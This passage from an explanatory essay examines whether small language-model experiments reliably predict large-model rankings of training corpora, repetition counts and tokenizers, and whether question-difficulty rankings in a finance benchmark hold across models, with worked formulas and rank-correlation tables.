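The new score also changes what the small models have to predict. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same score for small and large models, so the 90% on Minerva MATH means that small models predict which corpus gives the large model the best bits per byte, not which one lets it solve the most problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested the two separately. On two mathematics benchmarks, no measure taken from small models predicted the large models' accuracy much better than guessing, but decision accuracy exceeded 80% when they judged both small and large models by probability. A developer who cares about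 solved problems therefore still needs evidence that the corpus with the best bits per byte also produces the most correct answers.

### When the learning rate changes the order

All DataDecide models of a given size used the same training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that each corpus should instead be judged by how well it does with the settings that suit it best, because developers tune the settings of a large run to the corpus they have chosen.

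The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, mattered most. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters on a web corpus called DCLM and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original gave better results at one common learning rate, but the version with more duplicates removed did better at a slightly higher one.

Their explanation starts from a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the loss (the model's error in predicting held-out text) by approximately

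change in loss ≈ −aη + bη²

Here a is large if training on the corpus moves the model in a direction that also lowers the loss on the held-out text, and b reflects how sharply the loss curves along that direction. Suppose corpus A has a = 1 and b = 20, and corpus B has a = 0.8 and b = 5. At η = 0.001 the loss falls by 0.00098 with A and 0.00080 with B, so A looks better. At η = 0.02 it falls by 0.012 with A and 0.014 with B, so B looks better. When η is very small, the squared term is negligible and the order depends only on a.

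Wang and colleagues therefore propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The purpose of these models is to rank the corpora correctly, not to perform well. The researchers provide some theoretical support by proving that, for random-feature models (a simplified kind of neural network), a wide enough network with a small enough learning rate will very probably order two datasets as an infinitely wide one would.

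They tested the proposal on 23 corpora, tuning the large models separately for each one, which took more than 20,000 training runs. The ρ between the small and large models' dataset rankings was below 0.75 with standard learning rates, but with low ones it was above 0.92 for all three families of small models.

These results conflict less with DataDecide than the two papers' wording suggests. If scores are normally distributed, a ρ of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs are in the same order, and a ρ of 0.92 means about 88%. Wang and colleagues' "modest" agreement is therefore close to the 80% that Magnusson and colleagues call a strong baseline. But the two papers have different targets. A shared setting that happens to suit one corpus can raise its score at both sizes, which increases the agreement in DataDecide without showing which corpus would perform best after tuning.

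Wang and colleagues also measured how much a wrong choice of corpus raises the loss, which neither ρ nor decision accuracy shows. They took the few corpora that the small models ranked highest and compared the best of them, after tuning, with the best of all 23. With standard learning rates the loss could be more than 0.25 higher, while low learning rates kept the gap consistently smaller. For a developer who will use only one corpus, this gap is more informative than the order of the other 22.

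The low learning rate is a promising fix, but the evidence for it has limits. The 23 corpora include ten mixtures from one collection, six mixtures of the same two sets of web pages and four versions of DCLM, so they provide less independent evidence than 23 unrelated corpora. The experiments also cover only training that reads each text once. The largest target model, as in DataDecide, had about 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) stresses that small experiments alone can't establish whether their results carry over to larger models, so someone has to run larger experiments too.

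### When model size changes the order

Changing the model size can also reverse a ranking, even when the small experiments are precise. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) ranked ways of using a scarce dataset instead of ranking whole corpora. They mixed 100 million tokens of specialized text with general web text in a fixed proportion and varied how many times the model read the specialized text, so more passes also meant longer training.

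For models with 50 million parameters, 16 passes over a collection of mathematical and scientific text beat eight, but the ranking reversed at 80 million. At 520 million, eight passes needed half the training and had the lower loss in all 12 paired runs, by about 0.5 on average, which random error can't plausibly explain.

A short formula shows why more small runs wouldn't have prevented the mistake. Let m be the lead of 16 passes over eight in the small model, and let δ be the change in each option's loss from the small model to the large one. The lead of eight passes in the large model is then

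δ(16) − δ(8) − m

Repeating the small runs gives a better estimate of m but no information about either δ.

Wang and Kanamori's remedy is to keep a shortlist of three options. They train models of three small sizes, measure how far each option is from the best one at each size, and extend that trend to the target size to pick the three most promising. They fixed the shortlists before training the larger models. The shortlist contained the best of the seven options they had originally planned to test, for both medical and legal text and at both 200 million and 520 million parameters. Keeping the top three from the 80-million-parameter models instead would have missed the best option at 520 million for both kinds of text.

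Three options drawn at random from seven would include the best one 43% of the time, so four successes out of four are encouraging but not conclusive. The method also benefits because numbers of passes have a natural order, and the best number fell steadily as the models grew. Corpora have no such order, so a trend may be harder to extend.

*TokEval* (2026) gives a milder example. It ranks 18 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, by how well models trained with them predict text, at four model sizes.

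| Model sizes compared (parameters) | τ | Reversed pairs, of 153 |
|---|---|---|
| 222 million and 381 million | 0.882 | 9 |
| 381 million and 596 million | 0.922 | 6 |
| 596 million and 1.27 billion | 0.752 | 19 |
| 222 million and 1.27 billion | 0.765 | 18 |

The models with 596 million parameters predicted the final order no better than those with 222 million. High agreement between two small sizes is therefore weak evidence that the order will hold at the next size up.

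### Ranking questions by difficulty

Researchers can also rank types of test question by difficulty and check whether the order is similar across models. Here n is the number of question types, just as it was the five kinds of hint in the faithfulness studies. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with exam-style finance questions in English and Chinese. It ranked the question types from lowest to highest accuracy for each of ten models, then calculated Spearman's ρ for all 45 pairs of models. The average ρ was 0.91, and the paper concludes that difficulty is consistent across models.

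The paper gives the number of models but writes the number of question classes only as C. The classes it names in the same appendix are question types, of which the dataset has six. Ranking the six types by the published accuracies on the complete English questions gives this table, where 1 is the hardest:

| Question type | Five general models | XuanYuan3-70B | Fin-R1-7B | CFGPT2-7B | DISC-FinLLM-13B | FinGPT-7B |
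|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex calculation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Simple calculation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Applying knowledge | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Summary and judgment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Financial concepts | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Statistical methods | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The average ρ over the 45 pairs is only 0.54. Dai and colleagues don't specify which scores they used for the 0.91, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Excluding the two weakest models raises the average to 0.87. DISC-FinLLM-13B answered 13% of these questions correctly and FinGPT-7B 2%, less than guessing would normally achieve, so their rankings probably show little about difficulty.

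The five general models, which include GPT-5.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have identical rankings. Part of this agreement comes from shared error, since all the models answered the same questions. The finance models' rankings are less certain. Their scores on complex calculation are all multiples of one fifteenth, as they would be if only 15 questions counted. Each question would then be worth 6.7 points.

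The average over 45 pairs looks better supported than it is, because the pairs come from only ten rankings of the same six types. Adding models can make it more certain that models rank these six types similarly, provided the models are reasonably independent. It can't establish whether they would also agree on other types of question, because changing the list of types affects all 45 correlations at once. For example, leaving out complex calculation lowers the average from 0.54 to 0.37, and leaving out simple calculation raises it to 0.63.

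The same limit applies to Dai and colleagues' explanation of why some types are harder. They averaged each type's error rate over the models and compared it with features of the questions. The error rate had a correlation of 0.78 with the need to combine several pieces of information, 0.52 with the density of numbers, and 0.43 with length. With six types, a correlation of 0.78 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, and testing more models wouldn't increase the number of types.
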